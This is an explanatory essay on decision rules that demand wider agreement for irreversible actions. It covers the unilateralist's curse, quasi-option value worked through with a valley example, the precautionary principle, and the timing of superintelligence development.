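# Decision rules that require wider agreement for irreversible actions

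## What would it mean to require wider agreement for irreversible actions?

A tiered consent rule requires more agreement the harder an action is to undo. Under such a rule, one member of a group might be free to start something the others could later stop, while an action nobody could undo would need most or all members to agree. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have worked on parts of the idea for decades, mostly in relation to constitutions, environmental damage and dangerous research. It is also relevant to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, because some decisions such AI would make possible could be irreversible.

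Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, described a loose business version of this rule in the company's 2015 letter to shareholders. He compared irreversible decisions to one-way doors and reversible ones to two-way doors. He argued that companies should make the first kind slowly, after wide consultation, and let individuals or small groups make the second kind quickly. His main worry was that large organizations come to use the slow procedure for everything and stop experimenting. Consultation is weaker than consent, though, because a chief executive can consult everyone and then overrule them, which a tiered consent rule would not allow.

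### Approval thresholds and vetoes

A decision rule is a procedure for deciding whether an action goes ahead. Its approval threshold is the number or share of decision-makers who must agree first. If the threshold is one member, any member may act without anyone else's agreement, which is called unilateral initiative. A supermajority is a threshold above one half, such as two-thirds. A veto is the power of one actor or a small group to stop an action by refusing to agree.

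*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty technologically advanced nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost a degree. With an approval threshold of 1, the nineteen objections cannot stop it. With a threshold of 11, the nation that wants to act needs ten others to agree, and any ten nations that refuse can stop the program. With a threshold of 20, every nation has a veto. In general, a group of *n* members with a threshold of *k* needs *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop an action, so each extra approval required shifts a little power from the members who want to act to the members who want to stop them.

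Unilateral initiative for everyone is different from rule by one person. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock stress this in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). If anyone in a town could order road repairs at public expense, the town would repair far too many roads. A single commissioner in sole charge of repairs would cost the average taxpayer less. Similarly, unilateral initiative gives each of the twenty nations a chance to rashly approve the aerosols, whereas only one nation would have that chance if it alone were named to decide.

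### Two ways to be wrong

A group that decides on projects can make two mistakes. A wrongful approval lets through an action that the group should have stopped. A wrongful block stops an action that should have gone ahead. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how the approval threshold trades one for the other. In their model each member approves a given project with some probability *p*, which is higher for good projects than for bad ones because the members have some ability to tell them apart. If the members judge independently, the chance that at least *k* of the *n* members approve is

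P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. Raising *k* always lowers P, and it does so for good and bad projects alike. A higher threshold therefore buys fewer wrongful approvals at the price of more wrongful blocks.

Some numbers make the exchange concrete. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each member estimates a project's value with a random error. Take a project that is harmful by exactly one standard deviation of that error (the typical size of a member's misjudgment). Each member then has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. Take also a project that is good by the same amount, which each member has an 84 percent chance of recognizing. For a group of 20, the formula gives these results:

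| Approvals needed | Refusals that stop the project | Chance the harmful project goes ahead | Chance the good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 97% | almost 100% |
| 11 | 10 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1 | almost 0% | 3% |

Under unilateral initiative, the harmful project goes ahead even though nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic of twenty honest estimates. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They point out that a universal veto creates the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic estimate can then block a good project. They suspect that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution, come from honest differences of this kind, though others plainly come from national interest.

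The bare majority does almost perfectly in the table, partly because the twenty judgments are independent and their errors cancel out. Real decision-makers read the same reports and share many of the same blind spots, and when most of them are wrong together, a majority vote offers little protection. The members in both models also want the same thing and differ only in what they believe. Buchanan and Tullock instead assume that a group may knowingly choose what hurts some of its members. In their account, a higher threshold protects each person against losses that the others would impose, and unanimity protects completely. But unanimity is also very hard to reach, because every member's consent is needed and each can hold out for better terms.

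The table also counts all mistakes equally, however bad they are. A group that wrongly approves a reversible action can notice the harm, stop, and put things back, but no later vote can undo an irreversible one. If the group wrongly blocks a project, it can usually still approve it later, when it may know more, although delay has drawbacks and some opportunities do not return.

Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also applies, in a milder form, to actions that people can undo. Undoing an action takes resources, the damage may come before anyone notices it, and when members disagree, one may keep starting what another keeps stopping. So a rule that lets one member start a reversible project also has to specify how many members it takes to end it, because a project that nineteen members aren't allowed to halt isn't reversible in practice.

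### Four cases

An action can be good or bad, and reversible or irreversible, which gives four cases. "Good" here means that the action should go ahead, all things considered, and "bad" means that it should not.

| Case | Everyday example | Example after transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible good | A library tries longer opening hours for a month, and readers like them | AI agents run experiments to find a cure for a disease, and people can halt the work at any time |
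| Reversible bad | A town makes a street one-way, traffic jams follow, and the signs come down | A ministry gives its benefit payments to an AI system that makes more errors than the staff did, then gives the work back to them |
| Irreversible good | A dentist pulls an infected wisdom tooth | AI-designed genes that stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria spread through the wild population, with no bad side effects |
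| Irreversible bad | A player tells the coach about a surprise party | Governments hand their main decisions to AI systems with bad values and keep no way of taking them back |

The disease research example comes from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. It describes the prospect of many copies of the model working on their own and compressing decades of scientific progress into a few years. The last example takes up Marshall's (2026) worry, in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines. Such a handover need not be final. The ministry in the second row also gave a machine a job that people used to do, but it kept enough trained staff to take the job back.

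A single threshold for all actions handles at most some of these cases well. If anyone may act unilaterally, the cure research can start at once, but any government with the means can also make the final handover for everybody. A universal veto stops the handover, but in a group of any size it will probably stop the research too. Tiers are an attempt to avoid both problems. Reversible actions, good or bad, would go ahead in the expectation that people will undo the bad ones, while all irreversible actions would wait until many decision-makers agree. The drawback is that the malaria project, which is good but irreversible, would need the same wide agreement as a catastrophic action.

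A tiered consent rule sorts actions by whether they can be undone because decision-makers disagree about which actions are good. Sorting by goodness would be better if they could all recognize it, but then they would hardly need a threshold. The rule assumes that people can agree more easily on whether they could undo an action than on whether they should take it, and that assumption is open to dispute.

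### Irreversibility, size and risk

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would cost more than anyone would pay. The definition includes cost because reversibility comes in degrees. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that people can restore even a lost forest if they are willing to spend enough, and suggests that the useful question is what reversal would cost. In a strict sense every action is irreversible, because the time it took cannot be recovered, but a rule based on that sense would require the highest level of agreement for every decision.

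Irreversibility is different from size. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, as Sunstein remarks, but it calls for no special precautions. A highway is a huge undertaking, but a later government can remove it. Sunstein describes irreversibility as a kind of amplifier that makes a serious harm worse but leaves a trivial one trivial. For the same reason, his earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic harms. A workable tiered consent rule would presumably also need some minimum size. Otherwise, the player with the party secret would need a team vote before revealing it.

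The size of the effects is what counts, and a small act can have very large ones. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia and released them for hunting. Many others could have brought in rabbits but had not. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland, and Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of unilateral initiative gone wrong.

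Risk is different from irreversibility. Sunstein follows the economist Frank Knight in saying that people face risk when they can put probabilities on the possible outcomes, and uncertainty when they cannot. When a city cuts down a healthy old tree, the action is irreversible but involves almost no risk or uncertainty, because everyone knows what will happen. Other actions are very risky but easy to reverse. Amazon lost money on two services for outside sellers, Auctions and zShops, but it could close them and try again, and its third attempt, Marketplace, succeeded. Bezos argued that a company should always take a bet with a one in ten chance of a hundredfold return. That is good advice for someone who can recover from nine losses, but a society that makes an irreversible mistake with its whole future cannot try again.

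### The proposal

Under the proposal, any single actor may take an action that others could readily undo. The harder an action is to undo and the larger its effects, the more agreement it should require, from a majority to a supermajority and perhaps unanimity.

Buchanan and Tullock argued for near-unanimity on decisions that could strip people of established rights, and a much lower threshold for the ordinary business of government. But their thresholds depend on how badly a decision could hurt someone rather than whether it can be reversed, and a government may later be able to make up for even a severe loss. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) deals more directly with the choice between a reversible and an irreversible option. It models an electorate that may vote repeatedly on whether to leave a union it cannot rejoin.

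In AI policy, the best-known demand for wider agreement is a one-sentence statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the full text appears in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift the ban only if scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and if the public strongly supported going ahead. Several of them also want AI tools for medicine to move ahead quickly, so their demands roughly form two tiers. The line between the tiers depends on how capable and controllable the AI is. The statement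 doesn't mention reversibility or set a numerical threshold for either kind of agreement.

Askell and colleagues put the aim more modestly. They write that humanity does not have to get everything right in the transition through transformative AI, but it does have to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". A tiered consent rule would turn that aim into a procedure. The rule is most appealing if only a few of the powerful actors at that time are correct actors, meaning decision-makers who hold accurate moral beliefs and act on them. Even one correct actor could do a great deal of reversible good without asking permission, and could veto an irreversible disaster. But the other actors would have the same two powers, and could use them to start harmful projects and to block irreversible good ones. The question for the proposal is whether a rule could give correct actors enough room to do good, and still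 stop irreversible catastrophes, without letting other actors do too much harm or block too much good.

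## Why is waiting valuable when an action cannot be undone?

Economists have worked out the value of being able to decide later in a much simpler case than a voting group, in which one decision-maker chooses, over two periods, whether to develop wild land that nobody can restore afterward. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the decision-maker has an extra reason to leave the land alone if information about its value will arrive between the two periods. They called the size of this extra reason quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, worked out how quasi-option value relates to the value of information in general.

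### A valley as an example

Suppose a government can develop a wild valley now, later or never, but cannot undo the development. A developed valley yields benefits of 10 per period. A wild valley yields 7 in the first period and has an equal chance of yielding 2 or 20 in the second. The higher benefit might come from finding a useful drug in one of its plants. For simplicity, benefits count equally in both periods.

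If the government will learn nothing in the meantime, its best choice is to develop the valley at once, which yields 20. Preserving the valley in both periods yields 7 now and 11 later on average, or 18 in total. Preserving it now and developing it in the second period yields 17. Cost-benefit analysts often reason this way, replacing each uncertain quantity with its average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having done so too.

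Now suppose that scientists study the valley during the first period and tell the government what the wild valley is worth before it chooses again. The government then keeps the valley wild if it is worth 20, and develops it for 10 if it is worth only 2. The second period now yields 15 on average instead of 11, so preserving at first yields 7 + 15 = 22. Developing at once still yields 20, because the government cannot undo the development after the scientists report.

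| First-period choice | Total if nothing is learned | Total if the government learns in between |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Preserve | 7 + 11 = 18 | 7 + 15 = 22 |

Learning is worth 4 to a government that preserves the valley, and all of that value comes from the chance that the valley turns out to be worth little. Without a study, the government would have kept the valley wild in the second period anyway, since 11 is more than 10. Learning that the valley is worth 20 would not change that decision, but learning that it is worth 2, which happens half the time, would let the government switch to development and gain 8. The chance of finding the valley nearly worthless is therefore a reason to preserve it in the first period. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, similarly concludes that the prospect of better research on tropical forests should lead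 to more conservation now, even though the research may show that the forests are worth less than people think.

Let *W* be the later value of the wild valley and *D* the later value of the developed one. If the government learns both values before choosing, it can expect E[max(*W*, *D*)], the average of the better option in each case. If it chooses without learning them, it can expect only max(E[*W*], E[*D*]), the better of the two averages. The first amount is never smaller than the second, because a government that knows the values can still make the choice it would have made without them. In the valley example, the amounts are 15 and 11.

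If the government had already developed the valley, the scientists could study the plants just as well from samples, but their findings would be useless to the government. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) restates Hanemann's explanation that a government that preserves can change its mind when it learns more, whereas one that develops cannot, so later information has no economic value after development.

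### Two measures of the value of waiting

Preserving the valley makes learning worth 4, yet the government is only 2 better off than if it had developed at once. Economists have called both numbers an option value. The 4 is quasi-option value. The 2 matches a concept from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which treats a possible investment like a financial option, a right but not an obligation to buy something at a set price. Pindyck had already pointed out, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), that firms mostly cannot recover what they invest but can often delay investing.

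Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the two concepts by comparing three decision-makers. One expects to learn before the second period (*l*). Another can postpone the project but does not expect to learn (*p*). The last believes that the choice is now or never (*n*). Writing V(1) for the total value of developing at once and V(0) for the total value of preserving at first, the definitions are

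quasi-option value = V*ˡ*(0) − V*ᵖ*(0)

Dixit-Pindyck option value = max{V*ˡ*(1), V*ˡ*(0)} − max{V*ⁿ*(1), V*ⁿ*(0)}.

For the valley, quasi-option value is 22 − 18 = 4, which is what learning is worth to someone who preserves. The Dixit-Pindyck value is max{20, 22} − max{20, 18} = 22 − 20 = 2, which is how much better off the government is for being able to wait and learn, compared with the best it could do if it had to choose now or never. The two values differ by 2 because, on average estimates, preserving looks 2 worse than developing. A government that waits ends up with 27 if the news about the valley is good and 17 if it is bad. Compared with a certain 20, it gains 7 or loses 3, for an average gain of 2.

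Either number leads to the right decision if used correctly. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, the government should wait whenever the value is above zero. With quasi-option value, it can use Traeger's rule, which is to act at once only if the project's net present value (here 20 − 18 = 2) is greater than quasi-option value plus what he calls the simple option value. The simple option value is the value of being able to act later even if one learns nothing. It is zero in the valley, because developing later without new information is worse than never developing. The net present value of 2 is less than the quasi-option value of 4, so the government should wait.

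The simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later without new information, is easy to overlook but can determine whether waiting is better. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. Widgets sell for 200 now, and from the next period on they will sell for either 300 or 100 forever, with equal chance. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building at once is worth 600 on average. Waiting one period, and then building only if the price has risen, is worth about 773, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 173. The quasi-option value is 227. A firm that compared only this 227 with the 600 would wrongly build at once. It must add the simple option value of 545 to the 227 to get the full value of waiting, about 773.

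Fisher thought the two concepts were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed otherwise in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005). The values can still coincide when preserving would look best even without learning. For instance, both would be 3 if developing the valley yielded only 8 per period. The terms remain unsettled. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses that term for the gain over the best immediate commitment, which is 2 instead of 4 in the original valley example.

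### When waiting pays

Waiting to develop the valley is valuable because the valley's future value if left wild is uncertain, development cannot be undone, and the government can learn more before deciding. If the government knew that the wild valley would be worth exactly 11 later, it would have nothing to learn and should develop at once. The uncertainty must also be large enough to affect the decision. If the wild valley could only be worth between 10 and 12, the government would never want to develop it in the second period, and a study would be worthless. If the possible values were 22 and 0 instead of 20 and 2, the average would still be 11, but learning would be worth 5.

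If the government could restore the valley for free, it should develop at once, collect 10, and restore the valley if the news was good. This would yield 10 + 15 = 25, which beats the 22 from preserving first. Learning would be worth 4 whichever way the government began, so it would give no reason to wait. This supports the lenient side of a tiered consent rule, because when people can undo a project cheaply, they can often learn just as well after starting it.

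Most real cases lie in between. If restoring the valley costs 4, developing first is still better, with a value of 23 compared with 22 for waiting. The two plans break even when restoration costs 6, and above that the government should wait. Once restoration costs more than 10, nobody would pay for it, because a wild valley worth 20 is worth only 10 more than a developed one. The case for waiting therefore grows gradually as reversal becomes more expensive. A rule with several tiers fits this pattern better than a rule with a single line between reversible and irreversible actions.

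How long to wait should depend mostly on what can be learned, because waiting has no quasi-option value if nobody learns anything during the delay. Preserving the valley without a study is worth 18, while developing it at once is worth 20. The OECD also says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A weak study may not justify waiting either. If the scientists are right four times out of five, whatever the true answer, preserving is worth 20.2, barely more than developing at once. If they are right three times out of four, it is worth 19.75, and the government should develop at once. Even a perfect study would not justify waiting if it cost more than 2.

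Impatience also weakens the case for waiting. Preserving the valley means giving up 3 now to gain an average of 5 later, so waiting is worthwhile only if a benefit in the second period counts for more than 60 percent of the same benefit today. Waiting can also destroy something permanently, which the valley example leaves out.

### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

In the valley, the scientists do their work whether or not the government develops. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. They contrast it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information. For example, an oil company may not know whether a structure off the coast of California holds enough oil to be worth extracting. It has to drill exploratory wells to find out, and it would learn nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann accept a point made by the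 economist A. Myrick Freeman, and separately by Miller and Lad, that the usual conclusions about quasi-option value do not apply to such cases, because the need to learn is then a reason to do at least some development.

The best amount to develop depends on how much development is needed to learn. Suppose the government can find out what the wild valley is worth only by developing a tenth of it, and benefits are proportional to area. In the first period it gets 1 from the developed tenth and 6.3 from the rest. If the wild valley turns out to be valuable, the government keeps the rest wild and gets 19 in the second period. If not, it develops everything and gets 10. The total is 21.8 on average, compared with 20 for developing the whole valley at once and 18 for leaving it all alone. The best choice is therefore a pilot project, which should be just large enough to show what the wild valley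 is worth.

The chance to learn by acting can therefore increase or reduce development, depending on what the government would otherwise have done. In this example, the government runs a pilot instead of developing fully. If developing yielded only 8 per period, a government that ignored the chance to learn would develop nothing, so the same pilot would increase development. Freeman assumed that any development would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann reply that information may come more gradually, in which case the best amount of development may lie between a tiny pilot and full development.

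They also doubt that learning by acting is the usual situation in environmental decisions. The main uncertainty there tends to be about the benefits of preservation, which scientists can study without developing anything. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the example of a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. It grows back every year without replanting and is immune to several major corn viruses. Researchers found it through a deliberate search, but development could have destroyed it first. In a partly hypothetical calculation, Fisher and Hanemann estimated the expected future benefits of development at $3.111 billion and those of preservation at $0.763 billion. Learning was still worth $0.328 billion, because the wild plant might prove more valuable than development. On these figures, development would be justified only if its immediate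 benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

The difference between the two kinds of learning matters for a tiered consent rule because a pilot may be reversible even when the full project is not. A rule that judged the pilot separately could let one actor run it and require wide agreement only for the full project, when everyone would know more. This does not work for every project. For example, a gene that spreads by itself through a wild mosquito population may make a small outdoor trial impossible, and researchers would have to learn what they can in the laboratory.

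### What quasi-option value does not mean

Fisher and Hanemann wrote their 1985 note in reply to Freeman, who had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. They answered that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, which can be negative, whereas quasi-option value cannot. Suppose developing the valley yields 12 per period instead of 10. Preserving is then worth 23 with learning and 19 without, so quasi-option value is still 4. But developing at once is worth 24, so the value of learning is too small to justify waiting, and the government should develop the valley at once.

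For the same reason, the concept does not rule out irreversible actions. Arrow and Fisher wrote in their original paper, which Fisher and Hanemann quote, that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits and that one then weighs those benefits against the costs as usual. Sometimes the benefits still exceed the costs.

Quasi-option value corrects analysts' error of ignoring the chance to learn. Freeman and his critics agreed that it is not a separate benefit of wild land, as scenery and timber are. A government that has compared 22 with 20 has already counted the chance to learn, so adding another 4 for quasi-option value would count it twice.

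Quasi-option value is easily confused with option value, a concept the economist Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. Later research traced option value to risk aversion, meaning a preference for a more certain outcome over one that is better on average. Fisher notes that option value can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion, as Fisher and Hanemann state in their 1989 paper and in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986). The valley example illustrates this, because its calculation uses only averages. Developing at once yields a certain 20, while preserving yields either 27 or 17, so a government that disliked risk enough would develop rather than wait. People may therefore call for more care before irreversible actions because they expect to know more later, even if they are not risk-averse.

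### How strong is the effect?

The valley model deliberately simplifies the choice to all or nothing, and some of its conclusions depend on this. Hanemann found that some of them need to be modified when a decision-maker can choose any level of development. In that case, the prospect of learning does not always reduce how much one should develop at first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the prospect of learning calls for less initial development in more cases than economists had generally recognized, but not when people are very unwilling to give up benefits in one period for larger benefits in another.

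Few studies have estimated how large quasi-option value is in practice, and their results differ a good deal. The OECD describes work by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. It also describes a survey by Corrigan, Kling and Zhao about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated that the amount it would take for people to accept the improvement now, instead of waiting a year to learn more about its value to them, was more than 75 percent of their total willingness to pay, although only 158 people took part. So the theory supports a general preference for keeping options open, but it gives no standard amount of extra caution for every irreversible action.

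### From one decision-maker to many

The argument so far concerns a single decision-maker, so it supports only limited conclusions about consent. A minister who takes the scientists' study into account can preserve the valley without asking anyone. Giving each of twenty ministers a veto would not help if they all ignored the study, because they would compare 20 with 18 and vote unanimously to develop.

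A higher approval threshold might slow the ministers down, but the delay is useful only if somebody learns something and the group can then act on it. Suppose the study shows that the wild valley is worth 2, and one minister still vetoes development. If that minister would veto it whatever the study said, preserving the valley is worth 18 on average, and the group would have done better to develop at once. Waiting is therefore valuable only if the rule still lets the group approve development when the evidence supports it. Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann explain why one careful decision-maker should demand more from an irreversible project than from a reversible one, but their model does not include voting, so it cannot show whether a group should also require more votes.

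## What if waiting also causes irreversible losses?

In the valley example, waiting was safe because the government could still develop the valley later on the same terms. In many real choices, though, a project may be possible only for a short time, or people may die while officials study it. Inaction can then be as irreversible as action, and a rule that only makes action harder could cause the kind of loss it is meant to prevent.

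### The precautionary principle

Governments agreed in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) that, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The climate treaty of the same year has nearly identical wording (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). These are two of the best-known legal versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a possible harm before they have proof of it.

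The Rio wording of the precautionary principle is mainly a warning to states against putting off protective measures. People often read the principle more broadly, to mean that nobody should act until the action is proven safe. The Rio wording covers only cost-effective measures and contains no voting threshold. It also applies to serious damage that is reversible.

In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich sum up the principle as the view that the prospect of scientific progress should not justify delaying prevention. Whether this conflicts with waiting to learn depends on what happens in the meantime. A government that waits to develop a valley leaves the trees standing, while one that waits to regulate a factory lets the pollution continue.

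Fisher and Hanemann modeled the second situation in their 1986 paper and called it a sin of omission. Their example is a lake that receives sewage. Nutrients in the sewage feed the algae, and the trout decline. If another species takes the trout's place, the trout may never recover, even in clean water. A city can stop treating its sewage if it learns that the lake was in no danger, but it cannot bring back the trout if it waits and then learns that the lake was close to losing them. Here, quasi-option value is a reason to act early.

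### Sunstein's principle and his warning

Sunstein turned this reasoning into the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. In 2006, he wrote that regulators who face an irreversible harm but lack information about its size and likelihood should take precautions now to buy an "option" to prevent it later. For example, Judge Richard Posner argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would make it cheaper to slow or stop global warming later if it turned out to be severe. Sunstein's principle does not set how much extra to spend, which depends on the details of each case.

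In his 2008 essay, Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility. People who mourn an extinct species may mean that it was unique and that no amount of money is equivalent to it. On this view, irreversibility does not call for any particular amount of extra caution, but it affects how people should think about the loss. It also makes losses harder to compare when something unique would be lost on each side.

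Sunstein warns that there are often irreversible harms on both sides of a choice. Reducing the use of fossil fuels may increase the use of nuclear power, which carries irreversible risks of its own. Companies that replace their equipment to cut emissions cannot recover the money they spend on it. A principle that forbade every irreversible harm could therefore forbid both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein thinks waiting to learn more makes sense only when the delay causes little loss. He judges that the losses from warming justify the sunk costs of reducing emissions.

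A loss from waiting can reverse the decision in the valley example. Waiting is worth 17 plus half of what late development would yield. In the original example that yield is 10, so waiting is worth 22. Suppose late development would yield less, perhaps because a road contractor will leave. If it would yield 6, waiting is worth 20, the same as developing at once. Below 6, the government should develop immediately, even though it cannot undo the development and would have learned more by waiting.

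### When learning favors less precaution

Economists studied these opposing losses mainly in climate policy. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes them as the unrecoverable costs of action and irreversible warming. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyzed the tension between them. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, but also to invest less in pollution control in case the investment is wasted. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports an earlier result of Kolstad's in which faster learning reduces early emissions if pollution is permanent and controlling it involves no sunk cost. Once part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can either raise or lower early emissions.

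Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example. A government can pay $2 billion, which it cannot recover, to end all emissions of a pollutant. Each ton in the environment costs society $20 a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the cost from then on is $10 or $30, with equal chance. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation values the avoided damage at $2.5 billion, so the policy seems worth adopting at once. But the government does slightly better if it waits ten years and then adopts the policy only if the cost is high. The result changes with the rate at which the pollutant disappears naturally, which determines how reversible the damage is, and with the range of possible costs:

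| Pollutant that disappears each year | Possible later cost per ton | Gain from waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | $87 million |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | −$162 million |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | $506 million |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | $341 million |

When the damage is harder to reverse, as in the second row, the government should act at once. In the last two rows the uncertainty is greater, and waiting is better at either rate, even though the worst case is worse. Pindyck kept the average cost at $20, so the best case is also better, and in that case the government has more reason to regret a $2 billion policy it did not need. If the cost turns out to be high, the government will want the policy whether or not it waited.

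The economist Larry Epstein published a more general test in 1980. It concerns how the advantage of having taken a precaution depends on what the decision-maker later believes. Suppose that at the start of the second period the government thinks there is a probability *q* that the wild valley is worth 20 rather than 2. Having kept the valley wild is then worth

max(18*q* − 8, 0)

more than having developed it. Without learning, *q* stays at one half and the advantage is 1. With learning, *q* becomes 0 or 1 and the advantage is 0 or 10, which is 5 on average. The average rises because the graph of the advantage bends upward (it is convex), so the gain from good news is greater than the loss from bad news.

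Epstein showed that learning favors more precaution if the graph bends upward and less precaution if it bends downward. If it bends both ways, his test is inconclusive. With a sunk cost like the one in Pindyck's example, the graph bends downward. A government that has already paid for the policy can be at most $2 billion better off from then on than one that hasn't, because the second government can still buy the policy for $2 billion.

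In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. They then derived their own condition and added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model. For most of the parameter values they tried, a society that expected better information about the damage should cut its emissions less at first than one that expected none.

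People's attitude to risk also matters. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how much. They found that the prospect of learning leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion is how strongly people dislike a risk, and prudence is how much more they set aside today because they face a risk later. If *u* is the utility that people get from consumption, the condition is

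−*u*‴/*u*″ > 2 · (−*u*″/*u*′).

The prospect of learning has two opposing effects. People who will know more can adapt better to the damage, so they have less need to hold back now. But they do not yet know what the news will be, and prudent people save in case it is bad. With a standard type of utility function, where people's attitude to a given percentage gain or loss does not depend on how rich they are, the condition holds only if people would gladly accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. Many people would refuse that bet, and for them the prospect of learning would be a reason for less prevention now.

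Precaution can still be justified, because learning can reduce the best amount of early precaution and still leave it large. These models also mostly assume that society will be able to use what it learns, which nobody could do after human extinction. Their main lesson for a tiered consent rule is that an action's irreversibility does not by itself show that the group should wait. The group also has to know what it would permanently lose by waiting.

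### The cost of delay in the far future

The same problem arises on a larger scale with superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, some of them would die only because it came too late. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, which one can safely decline to play. A patient may die in surgery, but may also die while waiting for a better surgeon.

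In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. This compares launching now with never launching. A delay that makes the launch safer could be better than either.

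The more people die during a year of delay, the more that year must reduce the risk of the launch to be worthwhile. If people have a constant chance of dying and a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, 2.5 percent of them die each year. With a 20 percent risk of catastrophe at launch, waiting another year then benefits people now alive only if it reduces that risk by about two percentage points. But only about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day), because most people are not yet old. At that rate, a reduction of about half a percentage point is enough. A short delay is therefore considerably easier to justify than the assumption of a constant death rate suggests.

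Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Further waiting soon becomes unnecessary if safety research moves very fast, and is nearly useless if it moves very slowly. If the risk is extreme and safety research barely helps, the best choice in the model is never to launch. For many of the cases he considers, he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

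These results count only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom stresses in an introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. The largest omission is existential risk to future generations, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

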